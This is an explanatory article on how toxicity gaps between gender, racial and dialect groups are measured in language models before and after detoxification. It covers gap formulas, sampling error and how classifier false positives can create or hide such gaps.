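# Gaps in toxicity between gender and racial groups after language model detoxification

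## Toxic output, detoxification and the groups compared

A language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Models learn to do this from very large collections of web text, and some of their output is insulting, hateful or threatening. Detoxification aims to make such toxic output rarer by changing a model's data, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or the way it chooses the next token. It usually lowers the average rate of toxic text, but the rate can remain higher when a prompt names one gender or racial group than when it names another. This difference is a toxicity gap.

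The usual test gives a model sentence openings that differ only in the group they name, then compares the continuations. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the openings "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as". One continuation described the man as "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart", and one described the woman as "a prostitute under the name of Hariya". Because the model chooses its words partly at random, two sentences are weak evidence, so Sheng and colleagues collected 500 continuations for each group and each kind of opening. They scored these for regard, meaning whether a text makes the group look good or bad. Negative continuations were more frequent for women than for men after openings about jobs, but more frequent for men after openings such as "was described as", so even the direction of a difference can depend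 on the wording of the opening.

The procedure used to measure regard, which is distinct from toxicity, can also be used to count toxic continuations. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) used stems such as "Women can" and collected 10,000 continuations per group from each of 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They sorted the texts by topic and found 15 clusters with "rape" or "raped" among the most characteristic words. Fourteen came from GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3 models. In the clusters that leaned significantly towards women, 53 to 79 percent of the texts followed prompts about women, although such prompts made up only a third of the total. GPT-4 and GPT-5 produced no clusters with these words, but the gap between the groups in scores from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, showed no trend from the older models to the newer ones.

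### What counts as toxic

Toxicity means rude, disrespectful or hateful content, and in practice it means whatever a particular classifier scores as such. Many of the published figures come from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher score only means the classifier is more certain, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5.

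In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used these scores to define toxicity probability, a measure that later work adopted. They cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had a model continue each first half 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For the small version of GPT-2, it was 0.88 after toxic prompts and still 0.48 after non-toxic prompts.

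Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API and call it the de facto standard. They also found that its published definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, while the instructions for the people who labelled the training comments accepted either one alone. Researchers have used the same scores to clean training data and to grade the resulting models, so an error in the scorer can pass through both steps unnoticed. Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close the service at the end of December 2026, after which researchers will no longer be able to use it to rescore old outputs.

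An attribute is a dimension on which people differ, such as gender or race, and a group is one value of it, such as women. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) use these terms to separate toxicity from bias. Toxicity is a property of a single text, so one can score each text and take the mean. Bias, as they define it, is a difference between the distribution of texts that follow prompts about one group and the distribution of texts that follow prompts about another. Debiasing is any change meant to shrink that difference. A model that insulted men and women equally often would have no toxicity gap between them but would still need detoxification. In their experiments, gender is male or female and race is African, European or Asian, a simplification they attribute to the available datasets.

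### The group mentioned, the dialect used and the quality lost

Papers on the unequal effects of detoxification report three different things, often under the single name of bias.

One kind of gap occurs when a model writes more toxic text about one group than another. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) surveys studies of models that had no further tuning after pretraining. In these studies, prompts that mentioned women led to toxic text slightly more often. Prompts with LGBTQIA+ identity words led to harmful or offensive completions 13 percent of the time in fill-in-the-blank models with 350 million parameters, and up to 87 percent for some identities.

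Researchers also measure toxicity after prompts in a group's dialect. These prompts need not mention anybody. Welbl and colleagues gave a model with 1.4 billion parameters the beginnings of tweets in African American English (AAE) and White-Aligned English. The toxicity probability, as scored by Perspective API, was 0.72 for AAE and 0.59 for White-Aligned English. After strict filtering of the training data, it fell to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters, who saw 100 samples per setting, found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects both before and after filtering. Researchers often use AAE as a proxy for race, but this kind of result concerns how the model responds to speakers of the dialect, not how it writes about Black people.

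Detoxification can also make a model worse at handling text by or about a group, whether or not the output is toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured this on the medium-sized GPT-2 with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. One detoxification method multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets in White-Aligned English by 2.1 and that of harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" by 4.3. Lower quality can also be mistaken for safety, because a model that changes the subject or writes nonsense after a prompt in African American English (AAE) will get a low toxicity score.

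The main subject here is toxicity in text about a group. Dialect and loss of quality also matter, but a measurement of one of the three is not evidence about the other two.

### How detoxification works

Some methods change what the model learns from, and others leave the model as it is and change how it picks the next token.

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues a model's original training on a chosen kind of text. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Don't Stop Pretraining* for a purpose unrelated to toxicity. For example, further training on biomedical papers made a general model better at classifying biomedical text. Gehman and colleagues instead used about 150,000 non-toxic web pages. The model still learns to predict tokens, but only from non-toxic text, which shifts its weights towards producing text of that kind. This reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability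 after non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.23. The same procedure with toxic pages raised it to 0.77, so the reduction came from the choice of text rather than the additional training itself.

Data filtering takes place before the model is trained. Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, with Perspective API, deleted those above a threshold, and trained new models on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 left 85 percent of the documents, and a threshold of 0.05 left only 22 percent. With the stricter threshold, the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.17, but the model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. A more recent variant cleans the training text itself. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports results for GPT2-XL, LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B after training on texts that two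 small Qwen models had helped to detoxify.

The simplest detoxification method that leaves the model's weights unchanged is to block a list of forbidden words. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, this lowered GPT-2's toxicity only from 0.48 to 0.43, since text can be toxic without swear words.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) describes PPLM, a method that uses a classifier to steer a language model while it writes. The small classifier reads the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that store the text so far, and estimates how likely the text is to have some property, in this case toxicity. The gradient of that estimate gives the direction to move the hidden states to lower the probability. PPLM takes 3 to 10 small steps in that direction, recomputes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, draws one, and repeats the process for the next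 token. The classifier alone would soon push the model into unnatural text, so a second term penalises large departures from the original model's probabilities.

PPLM is slow, taking Gehman and colleagues 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. They measured a large fall in toxicity probability, from 0.48 to 0.17, but they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM instead of 25, which by itself lowers the chance of getting a toxic one. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested PPLM on GPT-2 Large with a retrained classifier and found almost no effect, with toxicity probability going from 0.520 to 0.518.

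Their own method, DExperts, uses two extra models. Liu and colleagues trained the "anti-expert" on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the "expert" on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. At each step the base model, the expert and the anti-expert all receive the same text, and each computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. With z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the new probabilities are

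softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, and α sets the strength of the correction. The formula multiplies each token's original probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and then rescales the results. For tokens on which the expert and anti-expert agree, the ratio is one, so the base model's relative probabilities don't change. Liu and colleagues mostly used α = 2. At that setting, if the anti-expert gives a token twice the probability that the expert does, the token's probability falls to a quarter of its original value before rescaling.

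The DExperts paper uses the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" as an example. The anti-expert gives more weight to "her" than to "his" as the next word, so DExperts makes "her" less likely. The word is harmless in itself and refers to a woman, so a correction for toxicity can also change how a model writes about a group. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts cut the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large from 0.520 to 0.128, while DAPT cut it to 0.360. Both methods raised the perplexity of the output by a similar amount, from about 25 to between 31 and 33.

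Preference training tunes a model on human or automated choices between answers to the same prompt. One common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that DPO includes a penalty that preserves the model's other abilities. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports a toxicity probability of 0.026 for GPT-2 Large with DPO and 0.254 without it.

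### Why a lower average can leave the gap in place

Suppose a model produces toxic text after 60 percent of prompts about women and 40 percent of prompts about men, and a detoxification method lowers these rates to 25 and 5 percent. Both groups are better off, and the average rate falls from 50 to 15 percent. The absolute gap is still 20 percentage points, but the rate for women goes from 1.5 times the rate for men to 5 times.

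This could happen with any of the methods above, because none of them compares the output for women with the output for men. DAPT and data filtering select documents by toxicity, PPLM follows the gradient of a toxicity classifier, and the DExperts formula contrasts toxic with non-toxic comments. The absolute gap shrinks only if the method happens to lower the initially higher rate by more percentage points than the other.

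Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large. They took 175 prompts containing a gender word from *RealToxicityPrompts* and paired each with a copy that had the word swapped for its counterpart. Perspective API scored the continuations. The right-hand column gives the absolute difference in toxicity between the two versions.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Toxicity difference between the versions |
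|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 71.4% | 20.6% |
| with DAPT | 52.6% | 25.1% |
| with PPLM | 70.9% | 27.4% |
| with DExperts | 19.7% | 20.0% |

DExperts removed nearly three quarters of the toxicity by this measure but barely changed the difference between the genders. With DAPT, the average fell and the difference grew. An absolute difference does not show which gender fared worse, and chance variation between samples inflates it, so a shift of a few points across 175 pairs should be interpreted cautiously. The DExperts result, a large fall in toxicity probability with little change in the difference, is much harder to attribute to chance.

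One open question is how to measure a toxicity gap, since the same outputs can show a stable difference between groups but a growing ratio. Another is why the gap persists when toxicity falls, and how much of it comes from the classifier rather than the model. A third is whether developers should address gaps by gender, race and other attributes together or one at a time, since reducing one gap may change another.

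## How a toxicity gap between groups is calculated

To calculate a toxicity gap, researchers choose prompts for each group, have the model write several continuations of each prompt, score the continuations with a classifier, combine the scores into one figure per group and compare the figures. Every step involves choices, but the formula used to compare the figures matters most for judging detoxification, because it can determine whether the gap grew, shrank or stayed the same for the same outputs.

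### Choosing the prompts

The simplest prompts are templates with a slot for the group. Yang and colleagues took ten templates for each attribute, such as "The ... had a job as", and filled the slot with two genders or three races, giving 20 prompts for gender and 30 for race. The versions of a template form counterfactual prompt pairs because they differ only in the words that name the group. A consistent difference between their continuations must therefore come from those words. Templates also make it easy to add groups. In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) put phrases such as "Catholic grandmother" into existing templates to produce 214,460 prompts.

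Templates all sound alike, however, and cover few of the contexts in which people write. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the available test sets, describes a trade-off between control and realism. Sentences from real sources are more varied, but they can contain social biases, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference in toxicity comes from the model or the prompts.

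*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) uses the first six to nine words of real sentences from English Wikipedia as prompts, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". It has 3,204 prompts for gender and 7,657 for race, and only the person's name indicates the group. All the gender prompts are about actors, so that a difference between professions is not mistaken for a difference between genders. But the prompts about men and women are still different sentences about different people, and there is no natural way to pair them.

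Yang and colleagues thought names were too implicit a signal of gender or race, so they replaced the names in BOLD prompts with phrases such as "The man" or "The black person". This turned 500 sentences into 1,000 matched prompts for gender and another 500 into 1,500 for race.

Testing detoxification requires prompts that often lead to toxic text, and *RealToxicityPrompts* has many of these. Toxic text is rare online, so Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Toxicity rates measured on the full set are therefore much higher than a typical user would encounter. Yang and colleagues drew their 175 gender-swapped pairs from a subset of 1,000 prompts. Their word list includes "she" and "he", but also pairs such as "nun" and "priest" or "mistress" and "master", so some swaps would change more than the gender.

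For dialect, the usual source is a set of 2,019 pairs of tweets that Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) built for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. They started with tweets of at least 15 words that an earlier statistical model had linked to African American English (AAE) with at least 99.9 percent confidence. Paid online workers then translated each tweet into standard English. To check the translations, Groenwold and colleagues showed 156 pairs to native AAE speakers and to people who switched between the dialects. The native speakers judged that the two versions had the same intent in 90 percent of pairs, compared with 95 percent for the other group.

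Some pairs also differ in whether they contain the n-word, which many classifiers treat as toxic. The translators were told to replace it in the standard English versions but to keep swear words that are not specific to AAE.

### Sampling and scoring the continuations

The model continues each prompt k times, often 25, and a classifier scores every continuation. Yang and colleagues excluded the prompt from scoring so that a rude prompt would not raise the model's toxicity score. Dhamala and colleagues also replaced people's names with "Person" before scoring, because a classifier's score can depend on which group a text mentions.

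Toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, is one way to summarise the scores. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) also defines two others:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the k continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score above the threshold, usually 0.5.

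Expected maximum toxicity does not depend on a threshold, so two prompts whose most toxic continuations score 0.49 and 0.51 contribute almost equally to it. Only the second counts toward the toxicity probability, which uses a threshold of 0.5.

*Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, notes that both expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability rise with k, the number of continuations, because a model is more likely to produce something toxic in more attempts. When Gehman and colleagues ran GPT-2 without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 continuations and 0.65 for 100.

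If every continuation has the same independent chance p of being toxic, the toxicity probability is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), 4.2 percent of GPT-2's continuations scored as toxic. With p = 0.042 and k = 25, the formula gives a toxicity probability of 66 percent, well above the 48 percent that Gehman and colleagues measured after non-toxic prompts. The two studies had different set-ups, but we would also expect a figure below 66 percent if some prompts are much riskier than others, because several toxic continuations of one prompt count only once.

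Under this formula, the gap also depends on k, the number of continuations per prompt. If 4 percent of continuations are toxic for one group and 2 percent for another, then with 25 continuations per prompt the toxicity probabilities are 64 and 40 percent, so a 2-point gap in toxic fraction becomes a 24-point gap in toxicity probability. If the toxic fractions are 20 and 10 percent, the toxicity probabilities are 99.6 and 93 percent, and a 10-point gap shrinks to 7. The gap in toxicity probability is therefore a poor guide to the gap in toxic fraction, and two gaps in toxicity probability are comparable only if k was the same.

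Readers also need to check what a paper means by these names. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) describes toxicity probability as the average toxicity score over several outputs. For Gemma 7B after toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability of 98.41 percent and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.84. An average score cannot be higher than the average maximum, so the 98.41 percent cannot be an average score. It is probably the usual measure, the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic output.

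### Formulas for the gap

Let pA and pB be the toxicity probabilities, or the toxic fractions, for groups A and B. For matched prompts, let aₘ and bₘ be the results for the group A and group B versions of pair m, and let M be the number of pairs. For toxicity probability, each result is 1 if at least one continuation of that version was toxic and 0 otherwise.

- Signed gap: pA − pB
- Absolute gap: |pA − pB|
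- Ratio: pA / pB
- Odds ratio: (pA / (1 − pA)) / (pB / (1 − pB))
- Worst-group rate: the highest p among all groups
- Pairwise difference: (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aM − bM|) / M

The sign of the gap shows which group the model treats worse, while the absolute gap does not. The odds ratio compares the groups' odds, meaning the number of toxic outcomes per non-toxic outcome, so a toxicity rate of 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4. The ratio of the non-toxic rates, (1 − pB) / (1 − pA), is above 1 when group A fares worse. Multiplying it by the ratio of the toxic rates, pA / pB, gives the odds ratio.

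With more than two groups there is no single gap, so the worst-group rate, which is the highest toxicity rate of any group, becomes useful. When there are many small groups, this rate tends to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy estimates.

Esiobu and colleagues compare many groups. They report the worst-group rate and the share of groups whose rate might be above the background, which is the rate over all prompts in a set. A group counts toward the share if the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval is above the background. For GPT2-XL on BOLD prompts, scored with the ToxiGen classifier, the share was 72 percent. The measure counts every group whose rate could be above the background, so a high share does not show that most groups have a problem. If every group had exactly the same true rate, most of the intervals would still extend above the background, and the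 share would be close to 100 percent unless toxic output was very rare.

### Why the pairwise difference is larger

The pairwise difference can never be smaller than the absolute gap between the two group averages. This follows from the triangle inequality, which Yang and colleagues apply in an appendix:

|(a₁ − b₁) + … + (aM − bM)| ≤ |a₁ − b₁| + … + |aM − bM|

Dividing both sides by M gives the absolute gap on the left and the pairwise difference on the right. In the absolute gap, a pair in which group A fares worse can cancel a pair in which group B fares worse, but both pairs add to the pairwise difference.

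For example, suppose there are 100 pairs of prompts, each with one version about a woman and one about a man. In 15 pairs only the version about a woman leads to toxic text, in another 15 only the version about a man does, and in the remaining 70 both versions give the same result. The two groups have the same average toxicity, so the absolute gap is zero, but the pairwise difference is 30 percent. The model's output may depend strongly on gender in individual cases without being more toxic for one gender overall.

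The two measures together give more information than either alone. If x is the share of pairs in which only A's version was toxic, and y the share in which only B's was, the signed gap is x − y and the pairwise difference is x + y, so a reader who has both results can work out x and y.

Part of any pairwise difference is due to chance. If both versions of a prompt have the same probability q of producing at least one toxic continuation, their results will still differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50 percent for q = 0.5 and 18 percent for q = 0.1 or 0.9. A model whose output did not depend on gender would therefore have a pairwise difference above zero. Researchers could measure this chance difference by running the same prompts twice and comparing the runs.

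On the 175 gender-swapped prompts, DExperts left the pairwise difference of GPT-2 Large almost unchanged. This does not prove that a gender gap persisted. Without a measurement of the floor, which is the difference that randomness in the continuations would produce by itself, some or all of the pairwise difference could be random.

### One model before and after detoxification

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT2-Large and DExperts on the 2,019 dialect pairs, with 25 continuations per prompt and Perspective API as the scorer. Here they report the rate for each dialect, which is enough to calculate all the measures. The first two rows and the last row of the table are their results, and the other rows are calculated from the first two.

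| Measure | GPT2-Large | with DExperts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, standard English | 73.5% | 18.2% |
| Toxicity probability, AAE (also the worst-group rate) | 83.9% | 29.8% |
| Absolute gap | 10.4 points | 11.6 points |
| Ratio of toxic rates, AAE to standard | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| Ratio of non-toxic rates, standard to AAE | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| Odds ratio | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Pairwise difference | 23.3% | 28.2% |

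DExperts made the inequality much worse as measured by the ratio of toxic rates, but removed most of it as measured by the ratio of non-toxic rates. The absolute gap and the odds ratio changed little.

DExperts lowered the toxicity probability by 55.3 percentage points for standard English and 54.1 for AAE, so the absolute gap hardly changed. Those reductions were 75 percent of the original rate for standard English but only 64 percent for AAE. Because a larger share of the toxicity remained for AAE, the ratio of its toxicity rate to that of standard English went up.

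This ratio also could not have been large before detoxification. The rate for standard English was 73.5 percent, so even a rate of 100 percent for AAE would have given a ratio of only 1.36. The relative gap in non-toxic rates, by contrast, shrinks after detoxification. Before detoxification, 26.5 percent of the standard English prompts and 16.1 percent of the AAE prompts led to no toxic text, a difference of about 10 points that is large relative to those rates. Afterwards the rates were 81.8 and 70.2 percent, so a difference of similar size was much smaller relative to them.

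The odds ratio does not depend on whether one counts toxic or non-toxic outcomes. DExperts divided the odds of a toxic outcome by about 12 for both dialects. In that sense it worked equally well on both, and the odds ratio between them stayed about the same.

Which measure to use depends on the question. The absolute gap shows how many more AAE prompts lead to toxic text, which was about 10 more in every 100 before detoxification and about 12 more after. The ratio of toxic rates shows which speakers bear most of the remaining toxicity. The ratio of non-toxic rates compares the groups' chances of getting 25 continuations without a toxic one. The odds ratio is suited to testing whether a method affected groups unequally when the overall level of toxicity also changed. The worst-group rate, which fell from 83.9 to 29.8 percent, is enough to show whether AAE speakers are better off than before.

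The pairwise difference shows how often a change of dialect coincided with a change of outcome. Combined with the signed gap, it also shows how often each version alone led to toxic text. Before detoxification, in about 17 percent of pairs only the AAE version did, and in about 6 percent only the standard version did. With DExperts, the figures were about 20 and 8 percent. In both cases, the AAE version led to the toxic text in a little over 70 percent of the pairs with different outcomes.

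If a paper reports only one measure, DExperts can thus look harmful, neutral or helpful for equality between dialects, depending on which measure it is. Reporting each group's toxicity probability prevents this, because readers can calculate every measure except the pairwise difference from these probabilities.

### Sampling error

A measured gap varies with the prompts and continuations sampled. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

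The 175 gender-swapped pairs are a good test case. The pairwise difference of 20.6 percent for GPT-2 Large corresponds to 36 pairs with different results, and the 20.0 percent for DExperts corresponds to 35. The whole change is one pair. The standard error of a share p measured on M independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/M), which here gives

√(0.206 × 0.794 / 175) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for GPT-2 Large therefore runs from about 15 to 27 percent.

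With DAPT, the pairwise difference was 25.1 percent, or 44 pairs. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the change from 20.6 to 25.1 would be about 4.5 points, as large as the change itself. The models were tested on the same prompts, so the true standard error may be smaller, but calculating it would require the results for each pair. The published figures are not enough to conclude that DAPT made the gender difference larger.

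The direction of a gap is also hard to establish with so few pairs. Only the 36 pairs with different results provide evidence about which gender fares worse. If gender made no difference, either gender would be equally likely to fare worse in each of these pairs, and the surplus of one gender over the other would have a standard error of √36 = 6 pairs. A split of 24 to 12, which is a signed gap of nearly 7 points, would be only two standard errors from an even split, so a real gap of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected.

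The 2,019 dialect pairs give much clearer results. Pairs in which only the AAE version was toxic outnumber the reverse by almost ten standard errors, both before and after detoxification. The standard error of the signed gap is about 1 point in each case, so the increase from 10.4 to 11.6 points could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase in the ratio of toxic rates, because the 95 percent interval for the ratio with DExperts is roughly 1.5 to 1.8, far above the original 1.14.

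Matching the prompts reduces the standard error of the gap. Some prompts lead to toxic text regardless of dialect, and comparing two versions of the same tweet cancels out this variation. If the dialect prompts had been unrelated sentences, the standard error for GPT2-Large would have been 1.3 points instead of 1.0.

Generating more continuations does not make up for having few prompts. Yang and colleagues repeated their test of the unchanged GPT2-base on gender templates five times, comparing average Perspective scores because toxicity probability is too noisy with so few prompts. The toxicity difference averaged 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between runs. That standard deviation reflects only the randomness of the continuations, because every run used the same ten templates. Ten different templates might produce a different result.

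An experiment in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) takes this into account. The models labelled texts rather than writing them, but the statistical problem is the same. Nineteen models labelled 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each in an AAE and a standard English version, 50 times per task, which produced 144,402 responses. The main test was a paired t-test, which compares the average difference within pairs with how much that difference varies from pair to pair. The test used one average for each version of a text, so the sample size was 15 or 20 pairs rather than 144,402 responses.

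### When toxic output is rare

An absolute gap cannot be larger than the higher of the two rates. If both groups have the same number of prompts and the average rate is r, the gap is at most 2r. For example, if a model produces toxic text after 1 percent of prompts, the gap is at most 2 percentage points, even if all of the toxic text is about one group. A small absolute gap is therefore not evidence that a model with a low toxicity rate treats the groups equally.

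Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) ran into this problem with three small models in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*. VaultGemma-1B was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence a model, and Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-2-2B were not. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens after BOLD prompts and after templates from another set, HolisticBias, and the Detoxify classifier scored the results. Tenorio and colleagues subtract the toxicity rate for women from the rate for men, and the rate for Black people from the rate for white people, so a negative number means more toxic text about women or Black people. The table shows the signed gaps in percentage points.

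| Model | BOLD, gender | BOLD, race | HolisticBias, gender | HolisticBias, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma-1B | −0.09 | −0.27 | +0.26 | −0.79 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.09 | −0.49 | +0.09 | −2.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.66 | −2.05 |

On BOLD, VaultGemma-1B and Gemma-3-1B have the same absolute gender gap of 0.09 percentage points, but in opposite directions, since VaultGemma-1B produced no toxic text about men and Gemma-3-1B produced none about women. The study used 6,020 BOLD prompts for the four groups together, so 0.09 percent of one group's prompts is about one completion, and a single different completion could have removed either gap. A ratio doesn't help, because it would require dividing by zero. Resampling the data to get a confidence interval also fails, because resampling a group with no toxic completions only produces more samples with none.

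Tenorio and colleagues say that the low toxicity rates on BOLD limit what one can conclude. The models wrote toxic text more often on HolisticBias, at rates between 2 and 6 percent, and all three did so more often about Black people than about white people. For Gemma-3-1B, the rates were 5.30 percent for Black people and 3.20 percent for white people. If each group had about 1,500 prompts, this gap of 2.10 points is nearly three standard errors from zero, while VaultGemma-1B's gap of 0.79 points is less than one and a half. VaultGemma-1B has the smallest race gap of the three, but its gap differs from Gemma-3-1B's by only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that differential privacy narrowed the gap.

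Detecting a gap between groups takes many more prompts when toxicity is rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between toxicity rates of 40 and 20 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 80 unpaired prompts per group, with one continuation each. For rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent, which have the same ratio, they need more than 23,000 per group.

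## How far the gap comes from the scoring tool and the prompts

A classifier that mislabels harmless text as toxic more often for one group than for another will produce a toxicity gap even if the language model's text about both groups is equally toxic. The opposite error, missing more of the toxic text about one group, can hide a real gap. The measured gap also depends on the prompts and the settings for generating text, so it can differ between tests of the same model.

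### Why a classifier scores groups differently

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. Words such as "gay" are more common in the toxic comments than in the harmless ones, so a classifier can predict the labels better by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite an early test by Jigsaw's researchers in which the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

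Classifiers also give higher average toxicity scores to African American English (AAE), as Welbl and colleagues note, citing 2019 reports by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues. Part of the problem comes from the labels, because annotators may not know that a word is harmless among speakers of the dialect. Sap and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by drawing annotators' attention to the author's dialect and race.

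When Welbl and colleagues scored tweets with Perspective API, 27.9 percent of those in AAE scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of those in White-Aligned English. These figures don't prove bias, because they don't show how many of the tweets were actually toxic. A better measure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a classifier marks as toxic. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots this rate for one toxicity model at every threshold. The rate is higher for AAE than for standard English at all but the highest and lowest thresholds, so no useful threshold would treat harmless text in the two dialects alike.

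Language models used as classifiers also make such errors, but the choice of test sentences can be the cause. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM marked 10.4 percent of non-hateful statements about Black people as hateful, and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Of the 13 statements about Black people that it mislabeled this way, 8 contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero, but the differences in missed hateful statements did not.

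### How unequal errors become a gap

Suppose that a share t of a model's texts about a group is truly toxic. The classifier detects a share s of the toxic texts and wrongly marks a share f of the harmless ones. It then reports a toxicity rate of

ts + (1 − t)f

If t and s are the same for groups A and B, the true gap is zero, but the measured gap is

(1 − t)(fA − fB)

The table shows the result for a classifier that detects 80 percent of toxic texts and has a false-positive rate of 6 percent for group A and 2 percent for group B.

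| Truly toxic, both groups | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Absolute gap | Ratio | False positives among texts marked toxic, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 2.4 points | 1.07 | 10% |
| 10% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 3.6 points | 1.37 | 40% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 3.6% | 3.9 points | 2.10 | 79% |

As detoxification makes toxic text rarer, the absolute gap grows slightly and the ratio nearly doubles, even though the model treats both groups the same throughout. When 40 percent of texts are toxic, most of the texts the classifier flags really are toxic. At 2 percent, most of the flagged texts about group A are mistakes, so comparing the groups mainly compares the classifier's error rates.

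Toxicity probability magnifies differences in false-positive rates, because one false positive among a prompt's continuations is enough to count the prompt as toxic. With 25 independent continuations per prompt, the measured false-positive rates of 7.5 and 3.6 percent become toxicity probabilities of 86 and 60 percent, so a gap of about 4 points grows to 26.

If the classifier also detects different shares of the toxic texts about the two groups, this adds t(sA − sB) to the measured gap. Missed toxic texts therefore affect the gap most when a model often produces toxic text, and false positives affect it most after detoxification. A classifier could hide part of a real gap before detoxification and exaggerate the remaining gap afterwards.

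### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with human judgments. For each version of their 1.4-billion-parameter model, they selected 300 continuations of *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts, each up to 100 tokens long. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each continuation on whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt. The researchers dropped "not sure" answers, counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and took the average. Detoxified models rarely produce texts with high Perspective scores, so the researchers included extra texts of this kind and weighted the results to compensate. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.48, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

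On average, people and the classifier agreed about which versions of the model were less toxic, so detoxification did reduce toxicity. But among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than expected from the scores, and the discrepancy grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were false positives, including one that described a beer with "a hint of spiciness" and scored 0.90.

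The rank correlation between human and Perspective scores, which is 1 when both put the texts in the same order, fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 after strict filtering of the training data. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers also filtered the model's output with a second classifier. That last model rarely produced text that Perspective scored as toxic, but the scores were also a much poorer guide to what people considered toxic.

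Identity words were especially common among the high-scoring texts. The word "gay" occurred in 0.7 percent of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1 percent of those that scored above 0.5. After strict filtering, it occurred in 30.2 percent of those scoring above 0.5. The same share for "Muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. One continuation merely mentioned gay people, in the phrase "an attractive place for a gay and lesbian weekend break", and scored 0.80. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent unclear and 34 percent toxic.

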